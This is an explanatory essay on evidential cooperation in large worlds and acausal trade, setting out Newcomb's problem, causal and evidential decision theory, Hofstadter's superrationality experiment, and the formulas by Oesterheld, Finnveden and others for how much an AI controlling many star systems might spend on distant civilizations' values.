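# The costs to an AI of mistaken multiverse-wide cooperation and acausal trade

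## How agents with no contact could have reason to cooperate

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. According to ECL, an agent can serve its own goals by helping distant agents it will never meet, as long as some of them reason much as it does and the universe contains enough of them. Oesterheld (2017) gave the first full account of ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the older name multiverse-wide superrationality.

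An AI that controls a few thousand star systems could use all their matter and energy for its own goals, or it could set aside a tenth for things that other civilizations would want to exist, such as a certain kind of society or art. Suppose those civilizations are too far away for any signal to pass in either direction, so they will never see the result or send anything back. On an ordinary reckoning, the AI simply loses the tenth. If the argument for ECL is sound, the AI gains overall, because agents like it elsewhere make the same choice and some of what they set aside goes to the AI's goals. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen warn in a funding proposal on Manifund that even an AI that shares human goals might forfeit everything humanity has if it mishandles dealings between agents with no contact. They think that an AI that handled such dealings well could make humanity's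 future far more valuable.

### Newcomb's problem

Whether the AI has any reason to give up the tenth depends on what makes a choice a good one. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

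| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so a follower of CDT takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Taking only the opaque box is excellent news about its contents, so a follower of EDT leaves the $1,000.

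Both theories rank acts by expected utility: for each possible state of the world, multiply its probability by the value of the outcome, then add up the products. They differ over which probability to use. With A for an act, S for a state and u for value:

- EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A, S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S would hold if the agent did A) × u(A, S)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential formula values the opaque box alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and both boxes at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. On the causal formula, the probability that the million is there is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so taking both boxes is worth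 exactly $1,000 more. The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate, because with these sums EDT favors the opaque box alone once accuracy passes 50.05%. When the prize is large enough, a very weak link between choice and outcome can determine which choice EDT favors, and ECL relies heavily on this.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can accept that an agent would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that giving up $1,000 afterwards is a mistake. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favored taking both boxes and about 20% favored taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Oesterheld thinks the arguments against CDT are much stronger. No experiment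 could settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about what happens after the agent's actual choice and disagree only about what would have happened after the other choice.

Critics of EDT usually test it with medical cases. In one, a fictional gene makes people inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't; among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to forbid it, and an agent who obeys loses the protection. Oesterheld gives two replies. First, the gene presumably works through a craving, so a decision that someone reaches by studying the figures reveals little about whether that person carries it. Second, the link between two similar reasoners doesn't require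 a common cause like the gene, because a procedure that outputs "cooperate" in one place will output "cooperate" wherever else it is run on the same problem. The second reply is persuasive for exact copies, but it is much less clear how far it applies to agents who merely resemble one another.

### Playing against a copy

ECL can rely on a similar mind instead of an uncannily accurate predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

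Now suppose the other player is a psychological twin, who thinks the same way as the first player. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of causal decision theory should still defect, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause the twin to do so. A follower of EDT expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, and so cooperates. This can hold even if the twin is imperfect. If p is the probability that the two choose alike, the expected payoff in dollars is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so an EDT follower cooperates whenever p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

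Oesterheld extends the case to twenty people who have no contact with each other. Each receives a letter that asks for a single reply, C or D. Sending C gives every other participant $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. The letter adds that the players think alike about such odd problems. If all twenty send C, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all send D, each receives $5. A player who is alone in sending D receives $43, and one who is alone in sending C receives nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C.

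That last fact is decisive for a follower of CDT. An evidential reasoner asks how many more of the others are likely to send C, given that she does. Sending C costs her $5 and each extra cooperator earns her $2, so she must expect more than 2.5 extra cooperators for it to be worthwhile. With 19 other players, her choice must be strong enough evidence to raise the probability that each of them cooperates by about 13 percentage points. The required increase shrinks as the group grows, and with a million other players on the same terms it is only 0.00025 percentage points.

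A player is unlikely to do even better by adopting the rule that everyone except them should cooperate. Nobody else has a reason to adopt a rule that favors this particular player. Whatever leads one player to make an exception for themselves will lead similar players to do the same, so adopting the rule is evidence that the other nineteen will also exempt themselves.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes trying a game like this on real people, with different payoffs from Oesterheld's. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and offered them money from *Scientific American*, where he had a column. Each reply counted as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen players, with the $3, $1, $5 and $0 payoffs given above. Each player would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen people defected and received $43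 each, and six cooperated and received $15 each.

Hofstadter had hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He called reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on that, and so on. Such players see that they will all reach the same answer, so they only need to ask which unanimous answer is better. He compared this to two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39 without communicating. Superrationality, in this sense, means cooperating because agents who reason alike will probably make the same choice.

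Hofstadter's friends mostly did not reason that way. The physicist Sidney Nagel defected with regret because he thought his choice would not affect anybody else's. Of the cooperators, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the choice to the old swindle of selling the Brooklyn Bridge and said he preferred being the buyer to being the seller, and Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted that six or seven people would cooperate, but he treated that number as fixed and defected.

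The trial gives some evidence of how much one person's choice reveals about another's, though not of which choice was rational. Two of the twenty players picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. As a rough comparison, an evidential cooperator needs 71% at these payoffs. Hofstadter later wished he had stated in the letter that all the players were highly rational. He also saw that resemblance can spread doubt. In a variant invented by his friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people gets $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone does, those who pressed get $100 and the rest get nothing. A player who wavers slightly has reason to think the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more.

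### What the agent already knows

Even among people who reason alike, the argument works only while a player doesn't know what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has watched many of these games and can predict the replies almost perfectly. As a player hands over her postcard marked C, he tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She now learns almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she loses the evidential reason to cooperate. If he gives every player a similar forecast, they all have reason to defect, and all end up poorer than if he had said nothing.

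One response is for an agent to be updateless, which means following the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. An updateless agent hands over the $100 even after seeing tails, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss. It would likewise send C despite the postal worker's forecast, provided that its choice of policy was evidence about the others' policies.

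### The argument for ECL

On Earth, people usually know a good deal about one another, and their own choices add little to that knowledge. Oesterheld therefore thinks superrationality has few consequences for ordinary life. But nobody can observe distant civilizations, so an agent's own reasoning may be among the best evidence it has about how they reason. There may also be enormous numbers of them. ECL combines the donation game with a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to hold very many agents that cannot causally affect one another. A spatially infinite universe would be enough.

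Oesterheld illustrates the exchange with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all the suffering within reach. Further work to reduce suffering would yield 1 unit of value by the agent's own values. The same effort could instead build a happy, inventive society, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has filled her world with interesting things but left much suffering that would be easy to prevent. If the two agents reason alike, the first agent's decision to build the society is evidence that the second relieves the suffering, and both do far better than if each had pursued only its own goal.

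For an AI with large resources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Very many agents exist beyond the AI's causal reach.
2. Some of them are correlated with the AI, in that its choice to help others or not is evidence about what they choose.
3. Some of these correlated agents have values that differ from the AI's.
4. They care about what happens in the AI's region, and the AI cares about what happens in theirs.
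5. The AI can find out enough about their values to serve them.
6. There are gains from trade: help is worth more to those who receive it than it costs those who give it, so that all the cooperators end up better off.
7. Correlation is a reason to act, even where the agent's choice has no causal effect on the others.

Therefore the AI should spend some of its resources on the values of agents it will never meet.

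Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. The agents most certain to choose as the AI does are near-copies of it, but near-copies probably share its goals, which leaves little to trade. ECL needs agents that make decisions in similar ways but have different values. Oesterheld holds that this is possible because a decision theory can serve any goal, so a sadist and a philanthropist could both follow EDT.

Premise 4 excludes more agents than it may seem to. Many people care mainly about those near them, and an agent with wholly local values gains nothing from a well-run galaxy outside its reach. ECL also offers little to an agent that cares only about its own conduct or states of mind. The same is true of the AI. If its goals concern only its own region, help from distant agents is worthless to it, and it loses whatever resources it uses to help others, even if every other premise is true.

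Under this argument, the agents the AI helps need not be the ones who help it. The AI may be able to benefit a civilization that can do nothing in return, while a third party benefits the AI. The AI needs evidence that agents like it follow a general policy of helping one another, and the agents it helps must also be disposed to cooperate. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) states that two evidential agents can cooperate without interacting if each thinks they will probably reach the same decision, but that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who would not return the favor.

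Decision theories other than EDT can also support premise 7. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists some variants of CDT and functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that FDT is ill-defined because an agent using it must work out what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return, and no well-posed question of that form exists. This criticism does not apply to ordinary EDT, which needs only conditional probabilities, but it weakens the argument that premise 7 is safe because so many theories support it.

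An AI that follows CDT would not rewrite itself to adopt ECL. If it learned that someone was going to copy it tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow, it would commit now to cooperating, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate too. But no commitment it makes now can cause civilizations that arose independently of it to cooperate. Oesterheld allows one limited exception. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, an agent's future branches are copies of this kind, and a CDT agent could commit to cooperating with them.

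### How ECL differs from acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents with no contact, each acting on a prediction of the other. Writers often mention it together with ECL, but it works differently. One agent models a partner, perhaps by examining its source code, and cooperates only if it predicts that the partner will cooperate on the same condition. The partner does the same. This could create an endless loop, since the first agent must predict the second, who is predicting the first. Oesterheld cites researchers who showed in 2014 that programs can sometimes escape this loop.

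An AI practicing ECL does not have to model any particular agent. It knows, or thinks it knows, that some agents reason as it does, and it treats its own decision as evidence of theirs. This takes far less computing power than modeling a trading partner, so Oesterheld recommends superrational reasoning to humans now, whereas discussions of acausal trade mostly concern superintelligent AIs. However, an acausal trader with a good model of its partner can withhold its side of the bargain if the partner would not deliver. An agent practicing ECL cannot check this, and if it has misjudged how similarly the other agents reason, it gives its resources away and gets nothing in return.

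### The history of the idea

Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" in 1983, although philosophers had discussed the basic argument in the 1970s. Gary Drescher discussed the argument at length in his book *Good and Real* (2006), calling it subjunctive reciprocity, and saw that it could justify helping those who cannot help in return. He also discussed the many-worlds interpretation but did not connect it to subjunctive reciprocity, so the cooperators he describes are people on Earth. Oesterheld connected the two ideas in 2017, in work for a research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

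The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists papers and posts from 2017 and 2018 and from 2023 to 2025, with none in between, and states that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". Work continues elsewhere. On Manifund, Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen describe a project on the decision theories that AI systems will come to follow, for which they have built a benchmark to measure how well language models reason about decision theory. They expect ordinary training to push AI systems toward CDT, because most multi-agent reinforcement learning produces CDT-like behavior. They fear that this tendency would last, since an AI that leans toward CDT would want its successors to do the same.

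## The rule that tells an AI how much to spend on others

Even if every premise of the argument for ECL is true, an AI still has to decide which sacrifices are worth making. It needs an exchange rate between benefits to others and benefits to its own goals, so that it doesn't, for example, foolishly give up a star system when a distant civilization would gain almost nothing. Oesterheld worked out a rate for a very simple case, and later writers have extended it to agents whose values partly overlap and whose choices are only loosely correlated.

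### When all the cooperators are alike

Oesterheld assumes that there are n agents and that their choices are perfectly correlated, so either all of them cooperate or none does. Their goals differ, and serving one agent's goals neither helps nor harms another's. Each agent can do one of two things:

- keep: produce b_u units of value for its own goals
- give: produce b_other units of value for each of k cooperators that it picks at random

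If the AI keeps, the others keep too. What they produce for themselves is worth nothing to the AI, so it ends up with b_u. If the AI gives, all n agents give. Each of them picks k of the n cooperators, so the AI has a k/n chance of being among any one giver's beneficiaries. Over all n givers it can expect n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. Giving is therefore better whenever

k × b_other > b_u

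Suppose k is 1, and a star system would yield 10 units for the AI's own goals or 11 for a random cooperator's. The AI should give the star system away, because by giving up 10 units it can expect to receive 11. So although it cares only about its own goals, it should give them no priority over any other cooperator's.

If the agents' decisions are perfectly correlated, an AI has no more reason to be generous when there are a trillion cooperators than when there are a thousand. More agents give in the larger population, but each is proportionally less likely to pick the AI, so the two effects cancel out.

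The number of beneficiaries, k, matters, and it can be very large if many agents value the same thing. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", which stands for whatever everyone values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium, and other people's simulations hardly at all. If everyone switches to consensium, each person loses one galaxy of simulations and gains a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which leaves them a thousand times better off. In Oesterheld's terms, k is a million and b_other is a thousandth of b_u.

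These people could sign a treaty, but Forethought applies the same reasoning to ECL, where agents can't. There, each dollar an agent moves to consensium might go along with more than $10^30 from correlated agents elsewhere. The figure can be that large only if vast numbers of agents reason alike, want different things for themselves and still share some goal. The article's authors disagree about how often agents who reason alike have different values, and so about how large the multiplier is.

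### When the correlation is weak

Perfect correlation is unrealistic, so Oesterheld also considers two agents whose choices are only partly correlated. Each can take b_u for itself or give the other b_other. If d is the difference that one agent's cooperation makes to the probability that the other cooperates, giving is better only if b_other exceeds b_u/d. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so b_other must be more than 5/3 times b_u. If d were 0.01, b_other would have to be more than 100 times b_u.

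The two-agent formula would rule out nearly all cooperation with aliens, but it doesn't carry over to a large world. With only two agents, the giver accepts a certain loss for a doubtful gain. With very many, the agent's own region is a negligible part of what it cares about. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* expresses this by splitting an agent's expected value into what it produces for itself and (n − 1) times what it can expect from each other agent, so the first part hardly counts when n is large. The agent then loses mainly because its giving is evidence that distant agents with the same values are also giving instead of serving those values. Weak correlation reduces this loss along with the benefit.

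*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) illustrates this with a million agents. An AI shares its values with 9,999 of the others and is indifferent to what the remaining 990,000 want. Each agent can either make $1 worth of what it values or make $3 worth of value and spread it evenly over all million agents. When the AI chooses an option, the probability that another agent chooses the same one rises by 0.2 percentage points if that agent shares the AI's values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't.

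| | If the AI keeps | If the AI gives |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI itself | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| From agents with the same values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| From agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

If both of the AI's influences are halved, giving is still worth more, at about $15 against $11. Dividing them by a hundred instead reverses the result, to about $0.33 against $1.20, because the AI's own dollar now makes up most of the total. Giving would be worth more again if the population were a hundred times larger. Very weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out giving if there are enough agents to make up for it. The choice then depends on how the AI's influence on agents with other values compares with its influence on agents that share its own.

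### Partly shared values

Chi and Aldred sort agents into those that share the AI's values and those that don't. In reality, an AI might care somewhat about what another civilization wants. Finnveden (2023), in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, allows for this. Finnveden wanted to know how much more people on Earth should care about the way AI systems treat distant civilizations, but an AI could use the same formula with its own numbers. The formula has five ingredients:

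- v(i) is the overlap between the AI's values and those of civilization i. It is 1 if the AI cares as much about a benefit to that civilization's values as about the same benefit to its own, and 0 if it doesn't care at all.
- c(i) is the AI's influence on civilization i, in the evidential sense: the extra probability that the civilization makes the matching choice, given the AI's choice.
- f is the average overlap across all civilizations.
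- a is the AI's average influence on civilizations, with more weight on those whose values overlap more with its own.
- b is its average influence with the weights reversed, so that civilizations with little overlap count most.

The AI can produce x units for its own values or 1 unit for the values of a random civilization. Without ECL, that 1 unit is worth f units to the AI, so the AI should produce for its own values whenever x is greater than f.

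With ECL, the AI must also count what each choice indicates about everyone else:

1. If it keeps, each civilization i becomes more likely, by c(i), to produce x units for its own values. The AI values those units at v(i) × x, so keeping is worth x × Σ c(i)v(i) in total.
2. If it gives, each civilization becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit a random civilization. The AI values each such gift at f, so giving is worth f × Σ c(i).
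3. The two are equal when x = f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i).
4. With N civilizations, the definitions of a and b make Σ c(i)v(i) equal to N × f × a, and Σ c(i) equal to N × (f × a + (1 − f) × b). Substituting these gives

x = f + (1 − f)(b/a)

This is the exchange rate: a unit for a random civilization is worth f to the AI because the AI cares about some of what that civilization wants, plus (1 − f)(b/a) because of ECL. If b equals a, the rate is 1 and the AI's own goals get no priority, as in Oesterheld's symmetric case. In Chi and Aldred's example, f is 0.01 and b/a is one half, so the rate is 0.505. Producing $3 for others is then worth about 1.5 times as much as keeping $1, which matches the table if the AI's own region is left out.

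Finnveden's estimates cover only evolved civilizations that care about the whole universe, not those controlled by misaligned AI. Finnveden sees a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, which a third of those civilizations might share. In the other two-thirds of cases, Finnveden expects to hold more complex values and to care about benefits to a typical alien civilization 10% as much as about benefits to those values. The average overlap f is then 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or about 18%. Finnveden is "pretty clueless" about b/a and guesses one third.

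With these numbers, the exchange rate is 0.18 + 0.82 × 1/3, or about 0.45, compared with 0.18 without ECL. ECL therefore multiplies the importance of helping others by about 2.5. The AI should give up a unit of its own value only if a random civilization gains more than 2.2 units, down from 5.6 without ECL. Finnveden warns that the inputs are "pretty wild guesses" and expects that further thought would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

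The results are very sensitive to both inputs. This table gives the exchange rate for several values of b/a, with the multiplier due to ECL in brackets. The last column is for an AI with more unusual goals, which overlap with those of other civilizations by only 1% on average.

| b/a | Rate if f is 18% | Rate if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (5.6 times) | 1.00 (100 times) |
| 1/3 | 0.45 (2.5 times) | 0.34 (34 times) |
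| 1/10 | 0.26 (1.5 times) | 0.11 (11 times) |
| 0 | 0.18 (no change) | 0.01 (no change) |

An agent that already cares a good deal about what aliens want has little room to care more. With an 18% overlap, the multiplier cannot exceed 5.6 unless the AI has more influence on agents who disagree with it than on agents who agree. An AI with peculiar goals starts with almost no concern for what aliens want, so nearly all its reason to help them comes from b/a. If b/a is one third, ECL would move that AI from near indifference to counting other civilizations' interests at a third of its own.

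Nobody has measured b/a, and informed guesses differ widely. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden estimates that the influence on people with different values is at least 10% of the influence on people with the same values. He would be surprised, though, if ECL made a random alien civilization's values count for more than half as much as one's own. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values, which would put b/a close to zero.

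### Why the beneficiaries need not repay

Neither formula requires the recipient to repay the giver. Chi and Aldred show why with three agents who reason alike. Agent A can take $1 or give B $4. B can take $1 or give C $5, and C can take $2 or give A $7. No two of them can help each other, so no pair can strike a bargain. But A can see its choice as keeping or giving, and C faces the same choice. If A gives, C probably gives too, and A gets $7 instead of $1.

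Repayment can even be impossible in principle. Oesterheld describes a long list of people who can each take $2 or give $5 to the next person down, so no player can ever benefit anyone above her. A player who doesn't know her position should still give, because someone above her probably reasons as she does, and her giving is evidence that this person gives too.

If the players learn their positions, cooperation can collapse. The first player has nobody above her and so no reason to give. The second player realizes this and keeps his $2, the third expects that and does the same, and so on down the list. Updateless players avoid this because they keep to the policy of giving. Oesterheld sees the same danger among civilizations of unequal power, since one that discovers it is the strongest may lose its reason to treat the others well.

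An AI can safely refuse to help agents who would never cooperate for acausal reasons, because its helping them is no evidence that they will help anyone. If other cooperators follow the same policy, they will also stop helping such agents, which leaves more resources for the AI and its fellow cooperators. No cooperator loses by this rule, so none has a reason to object. A stricter rule, such as helping only those who can return the help, is risky because similar agents would probably adopt it too and might then exclude the AI.

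Oesterheld also suggests that helping such free riders by accident does little harm, even if they make up 99.99% of all agents, because there are still so many cooperators. This is true when one act helps everybody at once, as in the donation game with twenty players, but not when an AI gives away a star system that can serve only one civilization. If only one recipient in 10,000 is a cooperator and the AI cannot tell which, then under Oesterheld's symmetric rule the gift must benefit its recipient more than 10,000 times as much as the AI loses by giving it. An AI that gives away physical resources therefore needs some idea of who else is cooperating.

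### Unequal options

Both Oesterheld's rule and Finnveden's formula assume that the agents face matching choices. Finnveden calls this assumption "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first pass. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* relaxes it with an example of two kinds of agent, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Each paperclip maximizer can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while each staple maximizer can make either for $6. An agent's choice to cooperate raises the probability of cooperation by 20 percentage points for others of its own kind and by 10 for agents of the other kind.

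If only one agent of each kind existed, no deal would benefit both, because their choices are too weakly correlated. If there are many of each, a deal is possible. Suppose the two kinds are equally numerous, and each paperclip maximizer gives up one paperclip to make six staples. Its choice is only half as much evidence about staple maximizers as about its own kind, so it needs more than two paperclips in return. By the same reasoning, each staple maximizer will give up fewer than three staples for the six it receives. Both kinds are better off under any deal in which each staple maximizer makes between two and three paperclips.

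In general, let g be what one side's sacrifice gives the other side and l what the side making the sacrifice loses. Finnveden finds that a deal exists whenever the product of the two sides' g/l ratios, multiplied by the product of their relative influences, is greater than 1. Here the result is 6 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1.5. The number of agents on each side cancels out, because a lopsided deal can compensate for unequal numbers. The rule assumes that everyone knows these figures and knows that the others know them, though Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive some uncertainty.

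The units also cancel out, so the test does not require comparing the value of a paperclip with the value of a staple. Oesterheld's rule needs such a comparison because b_other and b_u must be on the same scale. Choosing among the deals that pass the test needs one too. How to compare units across value systems is a separate problem.

### From an exchange rate to a budget

If value is linear, meaning that the thousandth star system is worth as much as the first, the AI should put each resource wholly to whichever use is worth more at the exchange rate. A rate of 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that it should spend 45% of its resources on others. At that rate, if every star system could produce either three units for a random cooperator or one unit for the AI, the AI should use them all for others, but if each could produce only two units for others, it should keep them all. A small error in b/a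 could therefore change the AI's spending on others from nothing to everything. *Universes can specialize* (2026) recommends that agents with linear values specialize in this way, with each universe producing whatever it is comparatively best at.

Diminishing returns lead to more moderate budgets. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes a case with two value systems, in which the value of resources within each region grows with their square root. If an agent thinks that half of all agents hold the other values, the best shared policy is for everyone to spend half their resources on the other side, which makes each side about 41% better off. If each side thinks that only a quarter of agents hold the other's values, the share falls to 10% and the gain to about 5%. The gain falls quickly because each side gives less and also gives less weight to what it receives. With logarithmic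 returns, which diminish faster, the gain falls more slowly.

The total an agent spends on others rises sharply as more value systems are added. In the 10% case, the other value system carries one third as much weight as the agent's own. If there were 99 such systems instead of one, the same square-root calculation would give each of them one ninth of what the agent spends on its own values, and together they would receive about 92% of its resources. An AI could therefore weight every other civilization's goals well below its own and still give away most of its resources.

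Other agents would not change their spending at all. Forethought points out that people today often seem to devote a fixed share of their resources to widely shared goals, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. ECL makes spending on shared goals achieve more by bringing in contributions from elsewhere, but an agent with fixed shares wouldn't spend more in response. Forethought nevertheless expects linear preferences to determine most spending in a very rich future, because people will quickly run out of worthwhile ways to satisfy their other preferences.

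## How a compromise between many value systems is weighted

An exchange rate is useful only if an AI can compare units of benefit to different civilizations. Giving and receiving equally would be the obvious deal if all the cooperators had equal resources and faced matching choices, but civilizations would differ in how rich they are, what they can make and how hard their goals are to serve. They therefore need a common standard for how much each one gets, and they have to arrive at it without talking to each other.

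### Sharing cake without talking

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who reason alike and know one another's tastes but cannot communicate. Each can send one box of cake to each of the others, and must do so before receiving any. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Player 1 owns one cake of each flavor, player 2 owns three vanilla cakes, and player 3 owns one strawberry cake.

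Suppose a cake in the flavor a player likes less is worth 1 unit to her, and player 3 values either flavor at 1. The table shows what each player would have under several divisions. In Oesterheld's division, player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets one strawberry cake, and player 3 gets two vanilla cakes.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
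| Oesterheld's division | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Division A: 3.5 vanilla to player 1, 1 strawberry to player 2, the rest to player 3 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Division B: 2.5 vanilla to player 1, 2 strawberry to player 2, the rest to player 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.5 |

All three divisions, and infinitely many others, are better for everyone than no exchange. Player 1 would choose A, player 2 B, and player 3 Oesterheld's. The players can't work out which one to carry out just from knowing that they reason alike, because their situations differ.

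### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

Oesterheld's answer is a compromise utility function, a single measure of value that every cooperator adopts and tries to maximize in its own region. He places one condition on it: if every participant likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that any function meeting such a condition is a weighted sum of the participants' own utilities. His proof contained an error, but others later proved the result. With u* for the compromise and λ for the weights, none of them negative,

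u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

The theorem assumes that both the participants and the compromise maximize expected utility, but it leaves the weights almost entirely open. An AI could put a weight of 1 on its own goals and 0 on everyone else's and still never oppose something that all the participants prefer, because the AI is one of them.

The participants' preferences don't determine the weights either. A utility function describes which gambles an agent would accept, and multiplying all its values by 100 doesn't change which ones. Utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka, an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. Choosing a unit for each participant's utility function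 amounts to choosing the weights.

Everyone has a strong reason to use the same weights, whatever those weights are. Suppose two partners each count the other's goals at half the value of their own, and each can either take 10 units or give the other 15. Both take the 10, because 15 units for the other count as only 7.5. If they weighted both sets of goals equally, each would receive 15. Johannes Treutlein proves in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that, more generally, when value adds up across regions and trade-offs vary smoothly, participants miss some gains that would benefit everybody unless they all maximize the same weighted sum.

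An AI can use common weights without spending equally on everyone. In Treutlein's model, the weights apply to what each participant expects to receive, so an AI can give less to partners who think that agents like it are rare. This is why each side spent only 10% of its resources on the other in one of the square-root cases above. So an exchange rate below 1, like Finnveden's, can be consistent with a shared compromise.

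### Following the compromise in one region

An AI cannot see what its partners are doing, so it needs a compromise that it can follow without knowing. This is possible if each participant's total value is simply the sum of what happens in each region:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

Suppose participant i's utility is a sum of terms uᵢⱼ(aⱼ), one for each agent j, where aⱼ is what agent j does and uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is the value of that to participant i. Oesterheld calls this additive decomposition. If every participant's utility has this form, the weighted sum of their utilities splits up in the same way, so agent j only has to choose the action that maximizes λ₁u₁ⱼ(aⱼ) + … + λₙuₙⱼ(aⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight on participant i's utility. Additive decomposition holds for an agent that wants as much total happiness as possible, but not for one that cares about average happiness or one that wants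 a certain theorem proved at least once somewhere. In the theorem case, the value of a proof depends on whether someone else has already found one.

Without additive decomposition, even perfectly correlated agents can do badly. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly five do, those five receive $1 billion each. All twenty agree about the best total, but none of them can work out from that whether to send. Their best strategy is for each to send with a probability of one quarter, which wins the money only about 20% of the time.

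### Ways of setting the weights

Harsanyi favored equal weights. One argument for them is that people who didn't know which participant they would turn out to be would count everyone equally. But the result depends on the units used to measure each participant's utility. With the units in the cake table, the total is largest when player 2 gets all the strawberry and player 1 gets all the vanilla. They get 8 units each, and player 3 loses her only cake. If player 3's numbers were multiplied by five, which wouldn't change her tastes, the total would be largest when she gets all six cakes.

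Range normalization removes this arbitrariness by setting each participant's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, but player 3 in the cake example still gets nothing. Oesterheld's main objection is that if a millionaire and a beggar want different things and their normalized preferences count equally, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little in return. An AI with a thousand galaxies would be in a similar position if its partners had one planet each.

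Range normalization, which scales each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1, can favor some agents over others even when all are equally wealthy. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares overwhelmingly about a rarely attainable state of affairs, and another who only sorts outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can move the second agent from 0 to 1 but barely affect the first, so the compromise nearly always serves the second. An agent that accepts range normalization because it expects to benefit also learns little about whether the agents who would lose will accept it. Range normalization is also impossible if an agent's utility has no upper limit.

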